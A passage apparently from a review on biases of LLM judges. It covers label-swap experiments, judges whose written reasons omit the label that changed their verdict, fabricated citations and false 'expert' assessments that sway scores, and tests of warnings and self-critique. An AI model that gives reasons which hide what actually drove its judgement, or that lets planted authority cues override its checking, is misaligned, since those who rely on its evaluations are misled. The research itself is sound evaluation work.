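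Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, even found a heavy penalty for bad references. With a detailed guideline, GPT-4o's average score fell from 9.12 for clean answers to 3.94 for answers with an irrelevant or incorrect reference, about the same as for answers with a factual error (4.00). A judge that detects a false reference has good reason to mark the answer down, so this doesn't contradict the CALM results, where the invented sources were meant to look plausible. However, the researchers don't explain how GPT-4o's average could be this low when they kept an altered answer only if a GPT-4o judge gave it at least 9.

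### Swapping labels between the same two answers

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) changed only the labels on the answers in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They used 100 pairs of factual explanations from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit answers written for beginners, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Six judges picked the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason. For the factual pairs, the prompt told them to consider correctness and clarity.

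Below the two texts, the prompt included an invented claim about each, for example that the first was written in 2025 and the second in 1950. The judge then evaluated the same texts again, in the same order but with the claims swapped, so a preference for the first position can't by itself produce a difference between the two runs.

The paper defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are exchanged. Its tables actually report a net difference:

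shift = P(picks the first text | label X on first, Y on second) − P(picks the first text | Y on first, X on second)

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives the underlying rates for GPT-4o. On the factual pairs, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label and 42% of the time when it had the 1950 label, a shift of 30 points. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts must therefore have changed, but the number could be higher. For example, if 35 had moved towards the newer label and 5 away from it, 40 would have changed and the shift would still be 30 points.

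The second measure, the acknowledgment rate, is the share of the judge's written reasons that explicitly mention the label. The table shows each shift for the stories in percentage points, with the acknowledgment rate in brackets.

| Judge | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated author | 2025 over 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) | 16 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) | 9 (1%) |
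| Gemma 3 27B | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) | 31 (0%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) | 29 (5%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) | 71 (0%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) | 14 (0%) |

For Claude 3 Haiku, swapping two invented dates changed the preferred story in at least 71 of 100 pairs. Labels generally had more effect on stories than on factual answers, though dates were an exception for some judges. The average shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. On the factual answers, the recency shift was 13 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 30 for GPT-4o, 32 for Qwen3, and 37 for both Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

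The preference for human authors was much weaker on factual answers, at 6 or 7 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3 and Llama 3. Any one of these four preferences could be chance, since labels giving the author's gender produced shifts between −6 and +4 with no consistent direction, but all four favored human authors. The gender results also show that the judges didn't respond to every label. Most of the shifts for education and dates are far outside the range for gender.

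The evidence on expert labels is more limited. In 2025, Marioriyad and colleagues tested them only with GPT-4o as the judge and only on factual answers. An expert label had an 18-point advantage over an unknown source, compared with 7 points for a label naming an ordinary human author. They conclude that the judge ranks experts above other people, but they did not compare those two labels directly.

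The preference for human authors probably isn't explained by the wording of the source labels, in which people "write" texts and language models "generate" them. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), which tested people and 13 models on literary passages, found a bias of similar size when the labels were "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

It is less clear whether judges reward the favoured label or penalise the other one. A 30-point shift could mean that "2025" helps, that "1950" hurts, or both. The Llama 3.1 8B results, where "GPT-2:" lowered scores and "GPT-4:" did almost nothing, make a penalty plausible. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing both runs with the judge's choices without labels.

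### Why the written reasons don't reveal the label

GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its reasons for the factual answers, although at least 30 of its verdicts changed when the labels were swapped. *The Silent Judge* reports that the model instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. Clarity is a criterion in the prompt, and the others would fit in a guideline. As with GPT-4's explanations in the business-etiquette example, each reason looks acceptable on its own, and the unwritten criterion becomes visible only when the labels are swapped.

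Judges that mention the label can still be influenced by it. On the factual answers, Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%, but their verdicts shifted by 37 and 32 points. On the stories, they mentioned the date in 0% and 5% of their reasons, and their verdicts shifted by about 30 points.

Mentioning a cue doesn't prove that it influenced the judge either. On the factual answers, Gemma 3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 46%, although their shifts were 0 and −3 points. So how often a judge mentions a cue is a poor measure of how much the cue matters.

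The prompt may account for some of the judges' failure to mention the label. Judges have to explain why the chosen response is better, and a date is not an obvious reason. The output format also puts the choice before the reason. A judge that follows this order picks a winner before explaining, so the explanation can't have guided the choice. Asking for the reason first might lead judges to mention the label or might reduce its effect, but the experiment doesn't test this.

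### Newer judges

The six judges in the label experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and those in the CALM tests from 2024. Newer models still respond to some labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning effort set to high where the model allowed it.

Each model picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, a design meant to remove differences in writing style. The judges scored these selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The prompt described each selection either as the judge's own or as the work of another language model, and either description could be false. Selections scored 0.43 points higher on average when they were labeled as the judge's own, regardless of which model had made them, and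 all ten judges showed a difference in this direction.

Because the judges had also scored the selections without labels, this experiment can separate rewards from penalties:

| Judge | Change with "your own selection" | Change with "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |

Two judges can thus show the same gap between two labels, one because it rewards the first label and the other because it penalizes the second. The effect also depends on the criterion. When the judges graded research proposals on a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.20 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. These effects are modest but could decide a close comparison.

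Labels matter less in some tasks. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluated comments that contained logical fallacies. The labels credited the comments to a person, an AI or both, and the judges' evaluations stayed fairly stable across them. A judge can find a fallacy in the text, whereas the value of a set of story ingredients is largely a matter of taste. Neither study tested expert labels or dates, so it is unclear whether the large shifts seen in older judges persist in current ones.

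### When a citation or a date is fair evidence

A citation is fair evidence if the source exists, supports the claim and is relevant to the question. In an answer about the safe dose of a drug, a citation lets the reader check the claim, and a guideline can reasonably require one. An answer with an invented source is worse than the same answer with no citation, because the invented source misleads anyone who relies on it.

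A citation is also weaker evidence of an answer's quality when a model can produce one easily. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identifies more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. It also finds that newer models cite more cases per document than older ones, and that these cases are less well known and harder to verify. Judges that reward the number of citations would encourage models to add more citations of this kind. Human preference data may contain the same incentive (see "The same cues shown to human raters").

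An answer's date matters when the facts may have changed since it was written. A 1950 answer about tax rates is probably wrong today, but a 1950 egg recipe still works. In the label experiment, the dates came from the prompt, not the answers, so a judge had some reason to believe them. Choosing the newer of two otherwise equal factual explanations would be sensible if the facts had changed since 1950. That reasoning doesn't justify preferring the newer story, because the date has no obvious bearing on a story's quality.

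An author's expertise can be useful evidence, mainly when the judge can't assess the claim itself. Moon and colleagues, whose code-grading tests are described under "Headings, lists and bold text", also tested comments about the programmer's experience. An experienced programmer may be more likely to write working code, but running the program gives far better evidence of whether it works than a comment that anyone could add.

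A judge that can't check a source should grade the answer as if the citation were absent and say that it hasn't verified it. If the verdict depends on whether the source is real, the judge should leave the case open for a person or a search tool. It shouldn't assume that every unfamiliar reference is fake, because that would penalise answers for citing obscure but genuine work. Labels are easier to handle because whoever runs the evaluation can remove those that don't bear on the guideline. Telling the judge to disregard them is less certain to work. "Telling the judge to ignore a cue" covers such instructions, including a test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* that used fabricated citations.

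Judges don't always use the evidence available to them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice when a document is outdated. The judges caught fewer outdated documents when a status line falsely described the document as in force, even though they could also read the newer document. A line that truthfully stated only that no replacement was on record had a similar effect. The judges apparently treated a gap in the record as evidence that nothing had changed.

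Judges that can check work with tools can still be swayed by a supposed expert's opinion. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge had to decide whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. The judge checked that all 200 rows had arrived and gave the work a score of 0.99. When the prompt included an "expert" assessment that wrongly criticized the work, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the work.

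## Telling the judge to ignore a cue

Telling the judge to ignore a cue adds less overhead than any other remedy for an unwritten criterion, since it takes only a sentence or two in the prompt and no extra calls. Judges may not follow the instruction, and the first well-known experiments contain some evidence on whether they do.

### The instruction in the 2023 prompt

Zheng and colleagues' default prompt for comparing two answers contains the sentence on length quoted earlier, along with instructions to avoid position bias and not to favour certain assistant names. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 favoured first answers and repetitive lists despite the instructions on position and length.

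The instruction was clearly not enough for these judges, but it may still have helped. The paper has no results for the same prompt without it, so its effect is unknown. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of pairs with the instruction, and might have done so in 95% without it, or in the same 75%. The single-answer prompt has no such instruction, but it can't serve as the control because it asks for a score rather than a comparison.

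One published example shows how a judge can break an instruction to ignore length while appearing to apply the criteria. A padded answer to a question about the central dogma of molecular biology described transcription and translation twice, the first time in paraphrase. GPT-3.5 preferred it as more comprehensive and cited the rephrased definitions as a reason. Claude-v1 called the repetition more in-depth and detailed. Neither mentioned length, and the prompt lists depth and level of detail among its criteria. Only GPT-4 identified the redundancy and chose the shorter answer.

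### A warning that names the bias

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* nearly makes the comparison that the 2023 paper lacks. Its standard prompt already asks the judge to avoid any potential bias, so the experiment tests whether a specific warning works better than a general one. Each specific warning names one bias, describes it and explains what shouldn't count. The authority warning, for example, tells the judge that fake citations and academic jargon don't make an answer more correct, and not to penalise an answer for lacking citations or sounding unsure.

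The study covers three judges and seven biases, with 500 samples for each bias. The three biases not yet discussed are bandwagon bias (favouring an answer because most people supposedly prefer it), sentiment bias (favouring a pleasant tone) and confidence bias (favouring assertive phrasing). For position bias, the figures below are the percentage of verdicts that stay the same when the answers swap places. For the other biases, they are the percentage of correct verdicts. Each cell shows the result with the standard prompt, then with the warning.

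| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 78.8 → 90.6 | 71.2 → 82.8 | 51.0 → 74.8 |
| Confidence | 99.0 → 99.0 | 92.4 → 96.0 | 92.8 → 96.4 |
| Bandwagon | 95.4 → 96.8 | 88.4 → 89.0 | 90.2 → 95.8 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 → 90.8 | 86.2 → 86.0 | 78.9 → 81.2 |
| Position | 87.4 → 85.6 | 80.0 → 83.9 | 83.7 → 86.4 |
| Length | 94.0 → 95.2 | 95.0 → 94.4 | 76.4 → 75.4 |
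| Formatting | 97.6 → 96.8 | 95.2 → 94.6 | 91.2 → 90.8 |

The abstract calls the improvements from the warning consistent, but 7 of the 21 figures fall and one stays the same. Most of the falls are too small to mean much, since 0.4 points is two verdicts out of 500. Three nearly identical runs of another method on Claude's position data scored 91.2%, 91.8% and 92.6%, so a change of about a point can arise without any real difference between prompts.

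The gain on authority is far too large for that explanation. Gemma 4 got 119 more verdicts right with the warning, and the other two judges got nearly 60 more each. The warning had no detectable effect on accuracy for length or formatting. All three judges were already above 91% on formatting, so they could not have improved much. Gemma 4 could have improved on length, but it got 118 verdicts wrong under the standard prompt and 123 wrong with the warning.

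The results for position bias are mixed, perhaps because of how the researchers worded the warning. The warning describes the bias as a preference for the first answer and tells a judge with that preference to reconsider the second. The swap tests showed that some judges favour the second answer, and this advice would strengthen that bias. That could explain why Claude became less consistent, but the paper doesn't report which answer it favoured. The prompts with the position and bandwagon warnings also include criteria about following the user's instruction that the published standard prompt lacks, so the warning may not be the only change in those two rows.

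### Bias or ignorance

Telling a judge to ignore citations won't help if it can't identify the right answer. As with the formatting pairs, the paper doesn't report the judges' accuracy on the authority pairs without the cue.

The authority and confidence pairs both come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, so their results can be roughly compared. With the standard prompt, Gemma 4 was right on 92.8% of the confidence pairs but only 51.0% of the authority pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 99.0% of the confidence pairs and 78.8% of the authority pairs. Both judges seem able to identify most of the correct answers, so a lack of knowledge probably explains only a small part of their errors on the authority pairs.

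However, adding a citation can change what an answer claims. One question asks what happens if you leave your phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one says that Sokolov and colleagues documented in 2021 that phones die. The wrong answer is partly a claim about a paper, which the judge can't look up, and it is harder to reject than the bare claim that the phone will die. Some of the errors may come from this change in content.

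Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy with and without the cue. Before they added an authority cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the human label on 84.5% of the pairs. The cue overturned only 3.1% of those correct verdicts, or about 2.6% of all pairs. Testing only the altered pairs could have led them to attribute to authority many errors that the judge was making anyway. Even the 3.1% may include some noise, since judges also change their verdicts when the input stays the same. Across all 12 biases, this judge abandoned 384 correct verdicts after the change but corrected 291 wrong ones.

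When a judge can't work out the answer, other remedies help more than telling it to ignore a cue. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 judgments with the default prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. All three prompts had the same instructions to ignore order and length, so those instructions can't explain the improvement.

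### Asking the judge to check its own verdict

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* also tests self-critique. The judge first gives a verdict with the standard prompt. It then receives that verdict with a definition of one bias, reasons in writing about whether the bias affected the verdict, and judges the pair again. Self-critique takes two extra calls but improved 20 of the 21 figures. The exception was gpt-oss-120b's figure for position, which fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. The table compares the average change across the three judges, in percentage points.

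| Bias | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | +15.7 | +10.5 |
| Confidence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Bandwagon | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| Sentiment | +2.2 | +3.4 |
| Position | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Length | −0.1 | +6.9 |
| Formatting | −0.6 | +2.4 |

Self-critique does better where the warning fails. On length, it cut Gemma 4's wrong verdicts from 118 to 42. The warning does better on authority. Claude made 106 errors there with the standard prompt, and the warning corrected 62 of them while self-critique corrected 28. The warning's final accuracy implies that it also turned three correct verdicts into wrong ones, whereas self-critique turned none.

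One of the uncorrected cases concerns Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent and later retracted paper on vaccines and autism. The question was what link the paper confirmed. One answer hesitantly denies any link between the vaccine and autism, while the other reports that Wakefield documented one. Claude first chose the second answer. In its critique, it noted that the research was fraudulent but found no authority bias, because the second answer addresses the question more directly, and it kept its choice.

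The researchers conclude that a warning works better here because the judge discounts the citation before forming a view, whereas the critique has to establish afterwards why the judge chose the answer. The wording of the critique prompt may matter as much, because it tells the judge to report bias only on clear, specific evidence and to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased. A relevant answer with a false citation will often be ambiguous. Asking whether the chosen answer would still be better without its citation would avoid the question of motive.

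Self-critique might also help just by giving the judge more room to reason, since the standard prompt forbids any explanation. A further test on Claude suggests that naming the bias matters too, at least in some cases. Wrong verdicts on length fell from 30 to 26 when the critique asked about "any systematic bias", and to 7 when it named the bias. On authority they fell from 106 to 96 with the general critique and to 78 with the specific one. The paper calls the general version nearly as effective, which is true for position and sentiment but not for these two biases. A critique that listed the definitions of all seven biases, without indicating which one applied, did almost as well on length and authority as one that named the right bias. An evaluator who doesn't know which cue will matter could therefore list several.

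A critique from another model isn't necessarily safer. Critiques from a model trained to detect four biases, including position bias, made all three judges less consistent on position. Gemma 4's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared similar remedies on older judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. A system prompt aimed at known biases reduced them by up to 19% on human-preference data and 14% on factual questions. General self-reflection reduced them by up to 10% and 16% respectively, and worked best for reasoning models. Worked examples of unbiased judging reduced them by up to 27% on preference data but were unreliable on factual questions. These are each method's best results, so they don't show which works best on average. On maths problems, *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues,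 2025) found that prompts designed to counter persuasive wording only partly removed its effect on scores.

### Overcorrection

A judge told not to favour citations may start to penalise them. The authority test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* can't detect this because the citation is always on the wrong answer, so a judge could score 100% just by rejecting the cited answer every time. Adding pairs with the citation on the right answer would reveal the penalty. In the table below, the first column follows Gemma 4's results and the other two are invented.

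| Judge | Citation on wrong answer | No citation | Citation on right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 51% | 80% | 95% |
| With the warning, if it disregards citations | 75% | 80% | 83% |
| With the warning, if it avoids citations | 75% | 80% | 55% |

The second and third rows have the same result in the only column the experiment measured. However, the judge has become much less biased in the second row, but its bias has largely changed direction in the third.

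The wording of a warning can encourage overcorrection. The 2023 sentence forbids length from having any influence. The newer warning tells the judge not to favour long answers or penalise short ones, but it doesn't forbid penalising long ones. Lukassen and colleagues found that five judges from 2026 already became less likely to choose a better answer when it was padded, and a one-sided warning could make that worse.

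Training can have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on preference data in which the rejected answers carried cues such as citations, attractive formatting or extra length. The training roughly halved the tendency of Qwen2.5-7B to abandon correct verdicts, compared with the same training without those examples. But it also produced an odd pattern in the judge's accuracy:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Original pairs | Pairs with a cue |
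|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Trained without the cue examples | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Trained with the cue examples | 72.1% | 77.4% |

A judge that ignored the cues would do about equally well on both kinds of pair. The judge trained on the cue examples does better when the cue is present, as you would expect if it had learned that answers with citations or heavy formatting are usually wrong. Filtering the altered pairs may have made the remaining ones slightly easier, but that can't be the main reason, because the other two versions did worse on the same pairs.

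Judges can react against a cue even without a warning. When Wang and colleagues added authority claims to wrong answers, the average accuracy of five judges fell from 61% to 47% on maths questions but rose from 66% to 74% on one set of human preferences. They suggest that a supposed expert's endorsement sometimes makes the judge check more carefully. Part of the rise may be noise, because GPT-4o's accuracy without the cue varied between experiments. It was 66% in this test, compared with 80% with the cue, but 76% and 78% on the same dataset in two of their other experiments.

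*Bias in the Loop* (2026), a study of judges that assess code, treats a large change in accuracy in either direction as a sign of bias. On hard test-generation tasks, distraction and length cues each raised accuracy from 59% to 75%. If the cue is on the wrong answer, a rise like this can mean that the judge is avoiding the cue, so it would be a mistake to report it as a gain in reliability.

Correcting for bias can also make results worse when the judge has none. In a simulation with an unbiased judge in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, a statistical method that allowed for bias found 79% of the top candidates, while a method that assumed no bias found 86%. The first method worked on the judge's verdicts, not its prompt, but the same caution applies to an ignore instruction. It makes sense to measure a judge's bias before telling the judge to resist it.

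### Rubrics, reasoning and combined methods

None of the nine strategies Soumik compared tells the judge to ignore a cue. The paper suggests telling the judge to disregard formatting, but doesn't test this. Its results do show whether other prompt changes are a good substitute.

The fuller rubric asks for scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Another prompt requires step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The combined method uses both and adds a position swap. The table shows how much more or less often the judge matched the benchmark's label than it did with the minimal prompt, in percentage points.

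| Judge | MT-Bench: rubric | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.0 | +7.2 | +11.5 | 0.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.0 | +2.0 | +7.5 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +2.2 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −8.0 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | −1.0 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −1.5 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |

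The rubric alone made no statistically significant difference on MT-Bench, and it made Llama clearly worse on LLMBar. Step-by-step reasoning never lowered agreement, but only Claude gained much from it. The combined method had the largest gains on MT-Bench and the largest losses on LLMBar. Ties from the position swap probably explain part of those losses.

A judge can agree with people more often without becoming less biased. On pairs with the same content in markdown and in prose, reasoning lowered Claude's signed bias score for formatting from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. With the combined method, the scores were 0.73 and 0.74, so Claude's preference for markdown grew slightly even though it agreed with people far more often. Both can happen because the MT-Bench answers differ in substance, and a judge can get better at assessing substance without changing how it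 responds to layout. The human labels may also reward some formatting.

Oddly, the combined method lost the benefit of reasoning even though its prompt also asks for reasoning. The rubric's clarity criterion may have given the judge a seemingly legitimate reason to credit headings and lists. Adding a sentence that excludes layout from clarity would test this and also supply the missing ignore instruction. Reasoning doesn't reduce every bias, either. It turned GPT-4o's slight preference for shorter answers into a clear preference for padded ones, as described in "The length of the answer".

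### Why a warning may work for citations but not for length

To ignore a cue, a judge has to work out what verdict it would have given without the cue. This is fairly easy with a citation. If an egg recipe attributes its ten-minute cooking time to a famous chef, the judge can disregard the attribution and check whether ten minutes is right. A claim that 90% of people prefer one answer is just as easy to disregard, and the warning against such claims cut Gemma 4's errors from 49 to 21.

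A recipe that is merely long contains no such sentence to disregard. The judge rates it as thorough and gives it credit for detail, as GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 did with the repeated definitions. An instruction to ignore length then leaves the judge nothing separate to discount, because it has already counted the length as detail. Formatting may work in a similar way, with the judge counting it as clarity.

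Judges don't seem to fail because they can't recognise the bias. Ye and colleagues asked two judges from 2024 to find the bias in a set of judging prompts. GPT-4 Turbo identified authority bias in 84% of cases and length bias in 90%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified them in 84% and 100%. If newer models are similar, they recognise length bias at least as well as authority bias, yet the warning helped only with authority. Position is also easy to name, but a judge can't reread two answers as if it had seen them in the other order, so the position swap does this instead.

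*The Judge Can Debias Itself* instead suggests that models already know about these biases but don't use that knowledge unless prompted. The paper recommends warnings for biases that an evaluator can foresee from the format of the task, and self-critique for those that depend on the content. Authority bias doesn't fit this division, because a citation is part of the content, yet the warning worked better than self-critique.

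The evidence for the subtraction account is still weak. Gemma 4's length errors occurred on maths problems, so self-critique may have worked by giving the judge a chance to recheck its arithmetic, which a warning does not improve. However, Gemma 4 was right on 91.2% of the formatting pairs, which also used school-level maths. A better test would use padded answers with no new facts, with and without an instruction to ignore length, and ask for criterion scores as well as a verdict. If the instruction changed the verdict but the padded answer still scored higher on completeness, length would still be affecting the judge's impression of quality.

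A correction outside the judge avoids this problem, because a program can measure the difference in length directly. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence after the verdict, using human preferences as the standard. Including which answer was longer as an input to the correction reduced the remaining error linked to length by about 32% on average, with an improvement on all five datasets. But this correction moves the judge towards the human raters' choices, so if the raters favoured longer answers for their length, the corrected judge will too.

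## The same cues shown to human raters

Correcting a judge towards human preferences helps only if the cue sways people less than it sways the judge. The most direct check is to show people and models the same controlled pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five cues: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness.

### Skew and miscalibration

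GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen one cue, then rewrote the result to remove that cue. The test compares the two rewrites, so both should contain any traces of rewriting. Most questions came from Chatbot Arena. The flattery test needed questions that state an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques, and the vagueness test used questions about language-processing research.

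Bharadwaj and colleagues use two measures:

skew = pairs in which the answer with the cue wins / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently / all pairs

Suppose people and a judge each pick the flattering answer in 50 of 100 pairs. Their skews are equal, but if they never pick it in the same pair, miscalibration is 100%.

For each cue, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. For four of the cues, the raters were paid participants in the US and UK, who each rated at most three pairs per cue and had to justify every choice in writing. Three of the paper's authors rated the vagueness pairs because the questions needed expertise. They already regarded a preference for vague answers to scientific questions as a flaw, so their ratings are less independent than the others. Neither the people nor the models received any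 grading criteria beyond choosing the better answer.

### Reward models

The table shows the skew of the human majority and the average skew of four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset.

| Cue | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Flattery | about 50% | slightly lower |
| Vagueness | much lower than the models | about 61% |

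People and reward models both strongly prefer structured answers, and they chose differently in only 12.6% of the pairs that tested structure. They chose differently in more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The reward models pick the answer with more jargon slightly less than half the time, so they differ from people on jargon because people dislike it, not because the models favour it.

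Low miscalibration can come from a shared habit alone. If two raters have skews s and h but otherwise choose independently, the chance that they disagree is

s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)

For structure, this is about 19%, so the observed 12.6% is only a little better than would be expected from two raters who shared only a preference for lists. For jargon, it is about 49%, and the observed figure is slightly higher, so the reward models' verdicts on those pairs provide almost no information about which answer people preferred.

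The human verdicts are also noisy. On average, 71.9% of the votes on a length pair and 74.1% of those on a flattery pair matched the majority. Three raters voting by coin toss would average 75%. The human skew of about 50% on flattery may therefore mean that the raters had no shared preference, in which case no judge could predict their majority well. On length, raters leaned towards the shorter answer overall but rarely agreed strongly on a particular pair. Agreement was higher on structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

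### Prompted judges

When prompted to judge the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. They also disagreed with the human majority on length and vagueness, where they were most miscalibrated.

The flattering rewrites were fairly restrained, since the instructions were to validate the user's view without overdoing it. A judge that picks them this often is probably responding to something other than usefulness. But the paper doesn't mention swapping the order of the answers, and GPT-4o often favoured whichever answer came first in earlier experiments, so some of the skew could come from answer order.

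### Inheritance from training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the reward models' preferences to their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, when only one of two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They argue that the models turn these slight preferences into strong ones. On the controlled pairs, the correlation between the cues and preference averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

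Reward models seem to inherit these biases from their training data rather than exaggerate them. Suppose a reward model gives lists a bonus of 0.1 points, while ordinary answers differ by several points. The bonus rarely decides between ordinary answers, but it decides almost every controlled pair, where nothing else differs. A weak preference in the training data can therefore produce a skew near 90% on controlled pairs even if the model doesn't strengthen it, and people showed a similar skew on the same pairs. On jargon, the models' 47.5% is closer to the training data than people's 20.9%. Jargon in ordinary answers may accompany real expertise, which would lead raters to choose those answers but reject rewrites that add only jargon.

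To reduce the bias, the researchers trained the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected answer contained the cue. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of drops for jargon and vagueness. It rose slightly for structure and flattery, where the models had not exceeded the human skew before the training, but both rises were within the margin of error. This shows that preference data can change a model's response to a cue, but not why the three prompted judges favor flattery, since their training data is not public and the reward models did not favor it.

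### Two studies of formatting

Soumik's human check seems to contradict the result on structure. Two annotators, one of them the author, chose between markdown and plain prose in 30 pairs with the same content. One picked markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, an average of 57%. On the same pairs, the five judges picked it as follows:

| Rater | Picks markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
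| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| Two people | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |

Soumik concludes that four of the five judges have a bias that people don't share, but Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people favoured structure as strongly as reward models did.

Part of the difference comes from how the studies count votes. Soumik reports individual choices, while the figure of about 90% reports the majority choice among three votes, and majority voting magnifies a preference. Since 80.7% of the votes on structure matched the majority, roughly 74% of individual votes must have gone to the structured answer. Soumik gives the 57% a margin of error of about 13 points, so the two results could be as close as 70% and 74%.

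The two studies also used different questions. Soumik's include creative writing, where even the judges showed little preference for headings, while the other study used short questions that people had put to chatbots. The other study's rewriting prompt asked for a more structured answer, which may also have improved how the content was organised. Its published prompt for producing the less structured version is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a misprint, but if the researchers used that prompt, the pairs didn't isolate the effect of structure.

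Soumik's comparison may overstate how far the judges depart from people. The two annotators agreed on 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance. If people prefer markdown weakly and choose inconsistently, a judge that applied the same weak preference consistently would pick markdown nearly every time. The order of the answers may also have inflated the judges' figures. Llama picked markdown 73% of the time and prose 3%, a signed bias score of +0.70. Its score was +0.40 when Soumik averaged both orders over the full set. A larger human study that showed the answers in both orders would settle how much of the gap between judges and people is real.

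### Citations in scientific answers

Controlled pairs exaggerate the importance of a cue because they hold everything else constant. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the effect of citations in ordinary comparisons of scientific answers. Its regression predicts which answer wins from differences in citations, length and content. Where the data permitted, it also controls for the type of question and the model that wrote each answer. The comparisons come from two datasets. SciArena has 12,249, made by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has only 169, made by annotators who have or are working towards a PhD.

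The researchers measured the diversity of an answer's citations by entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. Eight citations to one paper score 0, and eight spread evenly over four papers score 2. The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when its lead on a feature grew by one standard deviation. "Unclear" means the effect was not statistically significant.

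| Feature and dataset | People | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity, SciArena | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations, SciArena | −3.5 | −2.1 | unclear | unclear | −12.8 |
| Diversity, ResearchQA | +11.7 | +7.8 | +8.8 | unclear | unclear |
| Number of citations, ResearchQA | −6.5 | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
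| Mismatched references, ResearchQA | −10.1 | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Length, ResearchQA | +21.4 | +9.1 | +11.2 | +5.9 | unclear |

On SciArena, both people and the judges prefer varied sources, but the judges' preference is about three to four times as strong. On ResearchQA, people have the stronger preference. In both datasets, people preferred fewer citations once the regression accounted for source diversity, so a model trained on these preferences wouldn't learn to add citations indiscriminately.

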